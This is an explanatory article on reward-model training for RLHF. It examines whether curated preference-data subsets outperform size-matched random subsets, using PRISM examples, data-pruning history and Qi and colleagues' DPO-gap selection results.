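# Does curated preference data make reward models more accurate than a random subset of the same size?

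## What are reward models, and what does it mean to curate their data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models to produce text that people like, because people can't judge each of the millions of responses that a language model generates during training. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and developers use its scores in place of human judgement.

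Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. They also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses and to grade finished language models. Errors in the scores affect the trained model, the chosen response, or the grade, so researchers care about how accurate a reward model is and what data it was trained on.

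### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response someone preferred. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) includes several examples from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings. In one, a participant from Israel asked how to mow a lawn. One response listed a mower, gloves and protective eyewear, then began a set of numbered steps. The other was a first-person complaint about not having much money to spend on a mower. The participant gave the list 100 out of 100 and the complaint 12, so the label marks the list as preferred.

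Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Only the difference matters: adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then lowers a loss, which for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human label:

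loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

Both quantities follow from the reward gap, meaning the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Oh and colleagues scored the lawn pair with a general reward model, one that its developers had trained on broad preference data. The list got 5.79 and the complaint −1.93. The reward gap is 7.72, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−7.72)) = 0.9996, and the loss is 0.0004. Two more of their PRISM examples come out very differently:

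| Prompt | Human ratings (preferred, rejected) | Model scores | Reward gap | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to mow a lawn | 100, 12 | 5.79, −1.93 | 7.72 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| How to handle a confrontational coworker | 86, 66 | 3.18, 3.16 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.68 |
| How many countries use the death penalty | 85, 30 | −0.06, 1.02 | −1.08 | 0.25 | 1.37 |

During training, a pair moves the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. That value is close to zero for the lawn pair and 0.75 for the death penalty pair. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that contradict the model's current scores, whether their labels are correct or misclicks.

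Reward models are usually judged by pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random scoring would get 50%. How far above that a good model scores depends heavily on the test. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the non-coding part of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and found accuracies from 70% to 89%. Many of the labels there come from pairing a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. Ordinary people's ratings are harder to predict. In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on PRISM pairs, reached 64% on participants who were not in the training data. On that kind of data, a two-point gain is a seventh of the model's 14-point margin over chance.

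Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so the coworker pair, with its gap of 0.02, counts as a success just as the lawn pair does. More generally, Raj proves that multiplying all the scores for one annotator by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, leaves pair accuracy unchanged.

### Removing, flipping and reweighting

Curating preference data means changing what the model trains on according to some rule about which pairs are worth having. The simplest way is to remove pairs, and the curated subset is whatever an informed rule keeps. A curator who thinks the annotator chose wrongly can instead flip the label, so the rejected response becomes the preferred one. Reweighting keeps the pair and its label but multiplies its training loss by a weight.

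The death-penalty pair has a loss of 1.37. Removing the pair cuts its contribution to zero, flipping it lowers the loss to 0.29, and giving it a weight of 0.5 halves the loss to 0.69. Removal also reduces the number of pairs, while flipping does not. Reweighting keeps the nominal count, but a dataset with most weights near zero effectively has far fewer pairs. Some methods combine these approaches. For example, Oh and colleagues' SCPO (Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization) removes some of a country's pairs and reweights the rest.

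Any such rule needs a way to score the pairs. The scorer is often another reward model, and the gap between its rewards for the two responses indicates how strongly it agrees or disagrees with the human label. Curators can also prompt a language model to pick the better response or to judge whether an example belongs in the data. Mire and colleagues used GPT-4o in the second way to remove programming questions from their benchmark, which cut it from 2,985 examples to 1,843. They were cleaning test data, but curators clean training data by the same procedure. Other scorers are simple heuristics, such as response length, the distance between two human ratings, or signs of broken text. For example, one PRISM response about how many slices a cheesecake yields runs on into stray JavaScript, which a simple heuristic can catch.

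A scorer alone cannot distinguish a mistaken label from an unusual preference. The death-penalty pair came from a South African participant, who preferred an answer that gave a figure of 53 countries over one that called a precise number difficult to provide. The general reward model scored the second answer higher. A curator who trusts the scorer will delete this pair or flip its label. A curator who wants to learn where South Africans differ from the general model will keep it, and may instead remove the lawn pair, because the general model already predicts that preference correctly. Oh and colleagues keep the death-penalty pair, but acknowledge that some such disagreements may reflect inconsistent annotation rather than culture.

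### Whose preferences the pairs record

Annotators are not representative of the people who use language models, partly because many are hired through online platforms with uneven membership. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, counted the fluent English speakers available on Prolific, where they recruited. Of 111,572 people, 38,114 were in the United States and 37,408 in the United Kingdom, but only 2,021 were in Mexico, 455 in Chile and 310 in Israel. Every African worker who met their criteria lived in South Africa. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, suggest that some regions have become labelling hubs because English proficiency is high and wages are low. In an early feedback dataset by Bai and colleagues, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Mire and colleagues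 point out that outsiders know little about who annotated most reward datasets.

Developers then usually pool the pairs. The training data include the prompt, the responses and the label, but no information about the annotator, and Raj describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no individual annotator. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses. The 90 from one group all choose A, and the 10 from another all choose B. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, which means scoring A higher than B by log 9, or about 2.2. The ten labels for B narrow A's lead but can't reverse it, so pair accuracy is 100% for the larger group, 0% for the smaller group and 90% overall.

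In real data, groups agree about many pairs (hardly anyone wants the complaint about mower prices), and the majority's labels help the minority on those pairs. People within a group also disagree with each other. A model might separate groups to some extent by what they ask about, but judging by PRISM, probably not by much. Kirk and colleagues found that people of different backgrounds mostly raise the same topics, and that their ratings differ even when the prompt is the same. For example, one cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

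Kirk and colleagues also ran a simulation in which samples of 100 American participants chose a favourite among the study's 21 language models, then measured how well each choice suited everyone else. Samples of white participants appeared to choose at least as well for the population at large as representative samples did, but non-white participants fared worse under those samples' choices. The simulation compared finished language models and did not train a reward model, but a reward model can likewise do well on average while serving a minority worse.

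### The PRISM dataset

PRISM is the main source of data on how preferences differ between countries. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in November and December 2023, and 1,396 of them then talked with language models. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The team recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and spread the rest of the recruitment across other regions. PRISM is broader than earlier feedback datasets but still far from representative of the world's population. 48% of participants lived in the US or the UK, about 65% were white, and 99% of the text is in English. The participants included 86 residents of South Africa, 67 of Mexico, 65 of Chile and 61 of Israel.

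Each participant aimed to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four different language models responded to the opening prompt. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn, and participants rated those too. The full dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

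To turn ratings into preference pairs, researchers take two responses to the same prompt and label the higher-rated one as preferred. Two responses yield at most one pair and four yield at most six, because tied responses don't form a pair. Teams differ in how many of the possible pairs they use. Raj's 26,876 pairs come to roughly one per rated turn.

Converting the scores into preference labels discards how far apart they were and how high they were. A participant from Chile rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, and the resulting label counts as much as the one for the lawn. A Canadian rated two answers about Joe Biden's age 17 and 1, so the "preferred" response is one the participant clearly disliked. Preferences in later turns tend to be weaker, because both responses come from the same model and resemble each other. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise,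 and they cannot rule out that some participants gave high scores to a bad model because it was more fun to provoke. Pairs from the same conversation also share a rater and a topic, so a thousand pairs from sixty people carry less information than the same number from a thousand people.

### Unequal fit

Using PRISM, Li and colleagues computed what amounts to pair accuracy for each demographic group under nine reward models. Depending on the reward model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points by location, 0.8 to 5.6 by gender, and 7.8 to 16.1 by religion. The religious gaps are the least reliable, since PRISM has only six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and four Sikhs, and the gap between the extremes of many small groups will be large by chance alone. The evidence for location is stronger, with statistically significant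 differences for eight of the nine models. However, their test assumes independent observations, and pairs from the same person are not independent, so the significance is probably overstated.

Mire and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different people's prompts by using rule-based software to rewrite the same benchmark pairs in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Average accuracy fell by four points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 reward models. Some of the drop may come from stilted text rather than dialect, because speakers of the variety rated the naturalness of output from part of the software at about 3 out of 5.

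These gaps also seem to recur across models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American survey opinions and found that the groups they matched well or badly were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. A common slant in the preference data would produce this pattern, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

Preference data can be curated to remove bad labels or to make minority preferences more prominent. Studies often report that reward models trained on curated data reach higher pair accuracy than those trained on the full dataset. But a curated subset is smaller as well as better chosen (if the selection rule is good), and changing the amount of data can itself change accuracy, so the gain may come from either difference. Oh and colleagues raise this doubt about their own method and test it by comparing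 the pairs their rule keeps with the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

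## Why compare with a random subset of the same size, and what else must be equal?

To find out whether a selection rule works, a researcher has to train three reward models rather than two. One learns from the full dataset (F) and one from the curated subset (C). The third learns from a size-matched random subset (R), which holds as many pairs as C but takes them uniformly at random from the same dataset. All three start from the same model and face the same test pairs. If A stands for pair accuracy on that test, then

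A(C) − A(F) = [A(R) − A(F)] + [A(C) − A(R)].

The left side is the gain that studies usually report. The first bracket is the reduction effect, the change in accuracy from removing pairs at random. The second is the selection effect, the further change from using the rule instead of random selection to choose a subset of the same size.

Suppose a curator has 2,000 training pairs in shuffled order and keeps the even-numbered ones, a rule that selects no better than chance. Training for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of eight takes 750 updates on the full dataset and 375 on the curated half. The full-data model scores 61%, while the models trained on the curated half and on a random half both score 63%. The reduction effect is therefore +2 points and the selection effect is zero. Someone who compared only the full-data and curated models would wrongly credit the rule with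 the two-point gain.

The two effects can combine in several ways:

| Reduction effect | Selection effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive and larger | The rule more than makes up for the lost data, so C beats F |
| Negative | Positive but smaller | The rule picks better than chance, but the discarded pairs were still worth having |
| Negative | Zero or negative | The rule is no better than chance, and C loses to F |
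| Positive | Zero or negative | Any gain over F comes from training on less, and a random subset does as well or better |
| Positive | Positive | Both contribute to the gain over F |

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) report a real result close to the fourth row, from a study of instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate good responses. They fine-tuned the model Qwen2-7B on all of OpenHermes (about a million examples), on five random subsets of 10,000, and on 10,000 examples from each of several selection methods. On grade-school maths problems, the full dataset gave 80.1%, the random subsets averaged 82.6%, and DiverseEvol, a method that looks for examples unlike those it has already picked, gave 81.7%. DiverseEvol's 1.6-point gain over the full dataset therefore combines a reduction effect of +2.5 and a selection effect of −0.9.

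The benefit of choosing better examples can also cancel the harm of using fewer. When Xia and colleagues trained another model, Llama3-8B, on WildChat conversations, it averaged 54.6% across benchmarks with both the full dataset and 10,000 examples chosen by a method called ZIP. The random subsets averaged 53.4%, so choosing examples with ZIP made up for the 1.2 points lost by using less data. Comparing the ZIP subset with only the full dataset would have shown no difference.

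### How can removing pairs at random help?

Removing pairs at random leaves the share of wrong labels about the same. If 2,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, a random half will contain about 1,000 wrong labels among its 5,000 pairs, and 95% of draws will contain between roughly 960 and 1,040. The share of pairs from each group, topic or annotator also stays the same on average. Because a random subset contains the same kind of data as the full set, any improvement from training on it must come from how training responds to having less data.

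Fewer updates are the most likely reason. With a fixed number of epochs, half the data means half the updates. Reward models tend to learn patterns that hold across many pairs first. Later they fit individual labels, including wrong ones, because most of the training signal then comes from pairs whose labels still disagree with the model's scores. A run on less data may end before that overfitting becomes serious.

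The other reason is that researchers who build a reward model for one group usually start with a general reward model that is already fairly accurate, and each update on a few hundred or a few thousand new pairs can undo some of what it had learned. Oh and colleagues started with a general model that scored 64.1% on South African test pairs, and fine-tuning it on all the South African training pairs lowered its accuracy to 61.8%. In Chile, the same procedure raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.0%, so the general model had more to learn there.

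Xia and colleagues' maths results fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2 scored 72% on the maths problems and Llama3 scored 55%. Fine-tuning on a random 10,000 examples from OpenHermes instead of the full dataset raised Qwen2's score by 2.5 points and lowered Llama3's by 16. Whether using less data helps or hurts also depends on the test. Averaged over all the benchmarks, Qwen2 did 1.6 points worse with the random subsets than with the full dataset.

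A positive reduction effect is usually a sign that the full-data run was badly tuned. Halfway through its first epoch, a model training on shuffled data has seen only a random half of the pairs. If that model is better than the finished one, the researcher could have stopped there and kept it. It isn't identical to a model from a complete run on half the data, because most training schedules shrink the size of the updates towards the end. Still, a researcher who tunes the length of training and the size of the updates should lose little by having more data of the same kind available.

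The evidence suggests that training a reward model on fewer pairs usually lowers its accuracy only slightly. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on growing portions of four public preference datasets. With Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the pairs gave more than 95% of the full dataset's accuracy on held-out pairs. With SafeRLHF, the models needed at least half. Even a small loss matters, however. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, then 95% of that is 66.5%, and a loss of 3.5 points is as large as many of the gains that curators report. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that doubling a dataset of summaries added about 1.1% to accuracy, which suggests that halving it at random would lower accuracy by about as much.

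On RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data, training on more pairs often made no difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much more accuracy the whole set gives than 10% to 25% of it. This gain is the reduction effect with its sign reversed, so a curator would know in advance how much accuracy a filter has to recover.

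### How many random subsets?

One random subset is not enough, because some subsets score higher than others by chance. In Xia and colleagues' experiment on OpenHermes, the five random subsets gave average scores from 51.6% to 54.0% with Llama3 and from 57.0% to 59.3% with Qwen2. With Llama3, the selection method DiverseEvol scored 1.8 points above the worst random subset and 0.6 points below the best, so a comparison with just one subset could have shown either a gain or a loss.

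Luck matters more for small groups. If a dataset includes 20 pairs from one minority group, a random half contains 10 on average, but could easily contain anywhere from 6 to 14.

The usual remedy is to draw several random subsets, train on each and report both the mean and the spread. Oh and colleagues drew three per country and reported the mean. If a curation rule is no better than chance, the curated subset is just one more random draw, and it will beat all of five random subsets one time in six. It would have to beat 19 to bring that chance down to one in twenty. Few teams have the compute for 19 baseline runs, though a small reward model and a few hundred pairs need only a modest amount. The curated subset needs repeated runs too, because the order in which the model sees the pairs can change the score.

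### Random subsets in the history of data pruning

Researchers learned to take random subsets seriously through work on data pruning, which began mainly as a way to train image classifiers with less compute by dropping examples that seemed redundant. They proposed many scores for deciding which examples to drop. *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning* (2021) tested several on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and reported an "unreasonable effectiveness of random pruning". Choosing a new random subset at regular checkpoints during training worked better than keeping one carefully chosen subset from the start. The paper's explanation was that a large fraction of the images had no stable ranking because they were useful at some points in training and not at others. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (2023) found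 the same on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

The random arm had an advantage in these comparisons because its subset changed during training, which eventually exposed the model to many more distinct images than a fixed subset of the same size. The comparisons show that training on one fixed subset hurts performance, but they don't measure a selection effect as defined here.

Xia and colleagues compared fixed subsets of equal size, and none of the six methods they tried consistently beat the random average by more than a point. ZIP, which favours text that compresses poorly, came closest. On WildChat it beat the random average by 1.2 and 1.3 points for the two models, but on OpenHermes it was 0.1 points behind for one and 0.7 ahead for the other. Several of the six methods had done well in their original papers, on smaller, single-source collections.

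Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, reached a similar result for rules that keep the most difficult examples. They fine-tuned two language models on three multiple-choice datasets, using five measures of difficulty and six subset sizes from 1% to 75%. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Some difficulty measures performed best on particular datasets, and the same ones did so for both models, so the scores carried some information.

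*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing small training sets, gives the standard explanation for why random subsets can perform well. Large datasets contain many similar examples, so a random sample covers most of what is in them. According to the survey, random selection tends to fall behind once pruning removes more than about 90% of the data.

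These results don't settle whether curation helps reward models. Photographs and instruction examples mostly have reliable labels, while preference labels are noisy, so a good rule may have more bad labels to remove. Xia and colleagues also left out methods that score the data with a stronger outside model, because scoring a million examples that way costs too much. Preference curators often use such methods. Still, the earlier results suggest that a rule's plausibility is weak evidence that it beats random selection.

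### Tokens and updates

A curated dataset and a random subset with the same number of pairs can still differ in other ways that affect training, such as the amount of text. Many selection rules tend to pick short or long examples, even though nobody intended them to. Xia and colleagues found that one score, meant to measure how hard an instruction is to follow, picked instructions averaging just 42 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read) on OpenHermes. Another score tended to pick long responses.

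Selecting examples by length can produce a gain. When the same team grouped the examples by topic and chose within each group by length alone, Llama3 scored 3.2 points above the random average on OpenHermes and 2.2 points above it on WildChat. With Qwen2, the differences were 0.1 and −0.6 points. A more elaborate rule that happened to favour long examples could produce the same gain with Llama3, and its designers might wrongly attribute that gain to the rule's other criteria.

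Reward models should be less sensitive to the total amount of text, since each pair usually contributes one term to the loss however long its responses are. But they can still learn that longer responses tend to be preferred, and a curation rule that changes how often the longer response is preferred will change what they learn about length. A random subset can control for this if it matches the curated subset's distribution of response lengths, including the difference in length between the two responses in each pair.

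When the number of updates is fixed, a model sees each pair in a smaller dataset more often. Oh and colleagues trained their smaller model for up to 1,024 updates in batches of eight pairs, whatever the size of the dataset, so it saw up to 8,192 pairs, counting repeats. For a hypothetical country with 1,000 pairs, the model would see each pair up to about eight times. After a filter that keeps 58.45% of the pairs, the share in their random-subset test, it would see each remaining pair up to about 14 times. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, the model sees each pair equally often in every arm but gets fewer updates from the smaller sets.

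Either choice treats R and C alike, so the selection effect is still a fair comparison. The reduction effect, however, depends on the choice. Fixed updates add repetition to the smaller sets and fixed epochs shorten their training, so the same dataset can show a loss under one convention and a gain under the other. A researcher can report both, or choose the best number of updates separately for each arm. Another option is to use the changing random subset from data pruning. It gives the model as many updates as a fixed subset would, but spreads them over many more distinct pairs, and comparing it with R shows how much the loss of variety reduces accuracy.

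If the aim is accuracy alone, the computation used to choose examples doesn't matter, but a curator who claims to save computation has to include it. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites work in which selection methods that had looked effective were rarely still the best choice once researchers counted this computation. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight high-end processors to choose examples with DiverseEvol. Pandia and colleagues point out that nearly all their difficulty scores require training on the full dataset first.

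### Total weight and effective size

A common measure of how much data remains after reweighting is the effective size,

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each pair and Σ means the sum over all pairs. The formula comes from averages. If pairs are independent and equally noisy, the random error in a weighted average of them is as large as in an ordinary average of this many pairs. Equal weights give the actual number of pairs. If all the weight is on one pair, the effective size is one.

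Oh and colleagues print eight example pairs, two each with rounded weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The weights add up to 5 and their squares to 3.75, so the effective size is 25 / 3.75, or about 6.7 pairs instead of eight. Mild weights like these reduce the effective size only a little, but extreme weights can reduce it far more. If 999 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 500, the effective size is about nine.

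The total weight should also be equal. Halving every weight leaves the effective size unchanged but halves the loss, and with the simplest training algorithms this halves the size of every update. An apparent benefit of reweighting may then come from the smaller updates. Adam and similar algorithms, which rescale each update by the size of recent ones, cancel most of this difference, but not necessarily all.

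To control for both total weight and effective size, the researcher can compute the weights as usual, then shuffle them randomly among the pairs. Both quantities stay exactly the same, and only the connection between each pair and its own weight is lost. If the model is just as accurate with shuffled weights, the rule that produced them has contributed nothing. As with random subsets, this takes several shuffles.

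A method that both filters and reweights pairs is harder to compare fairly with a random subset. Oh and colleagues used the same weighting formula in their curated and random subsets. The formula gives a pair full weight when the general reward model agrees with its label and less when it disagrees, but their filter removes the pairs with the strongest agreement. The random subset therefore has more full-weight pairs and a higher total weight, even though the counts match. A stricter comparison would randomly assign the curated subset's weights to the pairs in the random subset. Effective size is only a rough guide, though, because pairs with large reward gaps contribute little at any weight.

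### The mix of pairs

Selection rules also change what the data are about. Pandia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters of similar text and compared each subset's distribution over the clusters with the full dataset's. Random subsets were always the closest match. Across methods and subset sizes, models tended to do worse the more their subset differed from the full dataset, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause. The correlations pool all the sizes, and smaller subsets may both differ more from the full dataset and produce worse models for other reasons.

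Xia and colleagues changed the mix directly. One of their worst methods, which chose examples by how badly the model predicted them, scored 5.4 points below the random average with Llama3 on OpenHermes. When they applied the same criterion within clusters instead of across the whole dataset, the deficit shrank to half a point. Most of the deficit had therefore come from the mix, but correcting the mix did not make the method better than random selection.

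A stratified random subset separates the effect of the data's mix of sources or topics from the effect of choosing individual pairs. The researcher divides the data into strata by source or topic, then randomly draws as many pairs from each stratum as the curated subset has. In an invented example, the full dataset is 80% casual conversation and 20% safety questions, while the curated subset is half of each. A reward model trained on the curated subset is 70% accurate, compared with 66% for a plain random subset and 69% for a random subset with the half-and-half mix. Three of the four points therefore come from the mix, and a curator could get them without scoring individual pairs.

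Those three points are real and the rule produced them, but whether they count as part of the selection effect depends on the claim. A paper that attributes them to a sophisticated quality score has misidentified the cause. A control can also be matched too closely. If a rule is supposed to work by changing the topics, a control with the same topics will make it look useless, so it helps to report the plain random subset as well.

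In PRISM and similar datasets, the random subset should contain the same number of pairs from each participant as the curated subset. A rule that keeps pairs on which the general reward model disagrees with the label may take a large share of them from a few people with unusual tastes or careless habits, while a plain random subset of the same size will be spread over more people.

The random subset can also be stratified to match the full dataset's proportions instead of the curated subset's, which makes its results steadier and sometimes better. Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into many small clusters and took one random example from each, which is close to stratified sampling. On the multiple-choice datasets, this mostly did no better than ordinary random selection. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many task types, it did somewhat better. With 5% of the data, the model scored 62.6% on a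 broad knowledge test, against 61.2% with a plain random subset and 62.2% with the full dataset. But on a programming test at the same size, the plain random subset scored almost five points higher. For preference data from many sources, a curated subset should probably have to beat both the plain and the stratified random subsets.

### Discarded pairs and other subset sizes

If a rule separates useful pairs from useless ones, the pairs it rejects should make poor training data. A reversed control tests this by training a reward model on the rejected pairs, or on as many pairs from the bottom of the rule's ranking as the curated set contains. If that model is less accurate than one trained on a random subset, the result supports the rule. If the bottom of the ranking does as well as the top, the score probably doesn't measure usefulness. If both ends do worse than a random subset, selecting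 from either extreme probably leaves out too much of the dataset. When a filter keeps more than half the pairs, the discarded set is smaller than the curated one and must be compared with a random subset of its own size.

Oh and colleagues weight pairs instead of selecting them, reducing a pair's weight when the general reward model strongly disagrees with its label. As a check, they also trained models with the reverse scheme, which increases the weight of such pairs. Averaged over seven countries, their scheme gave 61.1% and the reverse gave 56.6%, but two details weaken this as evidence for their choice. Ordinary fine-tuning with equal weights did better than both, at 62.1%. The reversed weights also have no upper limit. For one Canadian pair about learning Japanese, the general model scored the preferred response −1.5 and the other 4.75, which gives a weight of e^6.25, or about 518. A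 few such pairs could dominate the training, so the reversed model may have done badly because it was effectively trained on far fewer pairs. Shuffling the reversed weights among the pairs would have shown whether the drop came from this or from favoring the wrong pairs.

Whether a selection rule beats an alternative can also depend on the size of the subset. In an experiment on images, *BWS* (2024) found that methods based on optimisation beat methods based on difficulty when they kept a small share of the data, but did worse when they kept a large share. Pandia and colleagues saw a more extreme reversal on Tülu 3. With 1% of the data, a model trained on one difficulty rule's selection scored 7.5% on a set of reasoning problems, against 47.4% for a random subset. With 5%, the same rule scored 49.7%, against 48.8% for a random subset. Testing several sizes, each with its own random subsets,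 shows whether the effect of selection changes smoothly or appears at only one size.

### Equal tuning

Trying several sizes and reporting only the best one tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose nine versions of a rule are equally good, and each measured accuracy is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the best of the nine will look about 1.5 points better than it is. In practice, versions tested on the same pairs share some of their errors, so the inflation is smaller, but an average over random subsets isn't inflated this way at all.

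Oh and colleagues tried nine filtering thresholds and eleven settings for their weights. They split the participants into a training group and a test group, and they don't describe a third group for choosing among the settings. Researchers normally compare settings on a validation set, a separate collection of pairs, and then use the test set once. With PRISM, the validation pairs have to come from people outside the training group, because a model may learn a participant's habits from the training pairs and score better on that participant's other pairs.

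The random arm should also be tuned separately. A learning rate (the size of each update) that suits the curated subset may not suit a random one, and the full dataset may need a different number of updates from both. Each arm should be tuned over the same settings, with the best chosen on the validation set, and C, R and F should each get the same number of training runs. Otherwise, the measured selection effect will include any gain from tuning C more thoroughly.

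Choosing data sources by their results can exaggerate the measured benefit of selection, just as choosing thresholds can. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which presents a language model that grades other models' responses, compared 20,000 random examples with 20,000 chosen by a reward model, separately for several datasets. Filtering helped some datasets a lot and others less, and the results were used to decide which ones to filter. This is a sensible way to build a product, but averaging the gains over only the datasets chosen for filtering would overstate the effect of selection, because some of them will have been chosen by luck.

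Setting aside a separate validation set is hard when a group is small. Israel has only 61 residents in PRISM, and using some of them for validation leaves fewer for training or testing. One can instead choose the threshold on six countries, test it on the seventh, and repeat this with each country in turn. A country's test results then have no influence on the settings used for it, but this assumes that one threshold suits all seven countries.

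## Does selected data beat random data of the same size in general reward models?

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) has the most direct comparison for reward models trained on broad preference data. For each of several datasets, they trained reward models on all the data, a curated tenth and a random tenth, which is enough to calculate both the reduction effect and the selection effect.

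### Ranking pairs by an implied reward gap

Their selection rule uses a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. DPO makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The change in a response's probability then works as a score:

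implied reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy).

β is a positive constant that has no influence on the ranking. Suppose DPO has made a preferred response eight times as probable as before and the rejected one twice as probable. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.21 and 0.07, and the reward gap is 0.14.

Qi and colleagues calculated this gap for every pair using a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and its earlier checkpoint. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They reason that pairs with small gaps are harder for the scoring model and so produce larger updates in training. Their derivation assumes gaps of zero or more, but they rank pairs by signed value, so they select pairs with negative gaps first. In those pairs, the scoring model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Researchers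 disagree about whether such pairs are valuable or mislabelled.

They trained a different, smaller model, gemma-2-2b-it, with about two billion parameters, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and tested it on RewardBench. The datasets ranged in size from UltraFeedback, with 61,000 pairs, to SHP, with 385,000. SHP and Anthropic's HH-RLHF record human preferences, while the labels in the other three come largely from automated scoring.

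| Dataset | Curated 10% | Full | Random 10% | Reduction effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56 | 70.08 | 68.82 | −1.3 | +1.7 |
| Skywork | 75.88 | 78.12 | 71.89 | −6.2 | +4.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 73.91 | 70.18 | −3.7 | +3.1 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 75.62 | 73.92 | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.52 | 71.08 | 67.98 | −3.1 | +2.5 |

On each of the five datasets, the selection effect is positive and the reduction effect is negative, with averages of 2.5 and −3.2 points. On average, selection therefore recovers about four-fifths of the loss from using less data. The curated tenth beats the full data only on SHP, by half a point.

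Qi and colleagues write that their curated subset surpasses the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. The results show a lower rate on RewardBench, where the subset does better in ten of 16 comparisons, or 62.5%, across four categories and the four main datasets (all but HH-RLHF).

The paper describes its total scores as averages, but they don't equal the mean of the four category scores. With that mean, the curated subset scores 2.0 to 4.9 points higher than the random subset on the four main datasets, and it beats the full data on all of them except Skywork. So curated data beats random data with either set of totals, but the comparison with the full data depends on which set is used.

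### Could one unlucky random subset explain the difference?

Qi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and they apparently used only one random subset per dataset. In Xia and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments, random subsets of the same dataset differed by more than two points, so the 1.3-point difference on RLHFlow could easily be due to chance.

Luck is a poor explanation for the whole table, though. Besides their own rule, Qi and colleagues tested three other ways of choosing a tenth of the data: ZIP and DiverseEvol, which they adapted from instruction tuning, and SDPO, an earlier method for preference data. The random subset had the lowest total of the five on each of the four main datasets. If all five methods were equally good, the chance of random selection coming last on all four would be only 1 in 625. With the plain category means, it comes last on three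 datasets and second to last on the fourth, narrowly ahead of DiverseEvol. A systematic handicap, such as training settings that happened to suit the curated subsets better, would still produce this pattern.

Xia and colleagues had found that neither ZIP nor DiverseEvol consistently beat random selection by more than a point in instruction tuning. But on preference data, ZIP beat the random subset by 0.9 to 2.7 points and DiverseEvol by 0.5 to 1.7. On RLHFlow, ZIP scored 76.1, ahead of both the full dataset and Qi and colleagues' own rule. As originally designed, neither method considers which response people preferred, so their gains probably don't come from discarding wrong labels.

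Qi and colleagues also repeated their selection on the Skywork data with two other pairs of scoring models, from the Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 families. Those subsets scored 74.9 and 75.0, about three points above the random one. This shows that the curated result didn't depend on one lucky selection, though it doesn't replace testing more random subsets.

### Which abilities improve

The gains are uneven across RewardBench's categories. On Chat-Hard, which contains deliberately tricky comparisons, the curated subset beat the random one by 13.6 points with Skywork, 11.9 with SHP, 4.4 with UltraFeedback and 1.6 with RLHFlow. On Safety, it did better by 2.5 to 6.6 points. But on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, it did worse with three of the four datasets, by up to 5.7 points with RLHFlow.

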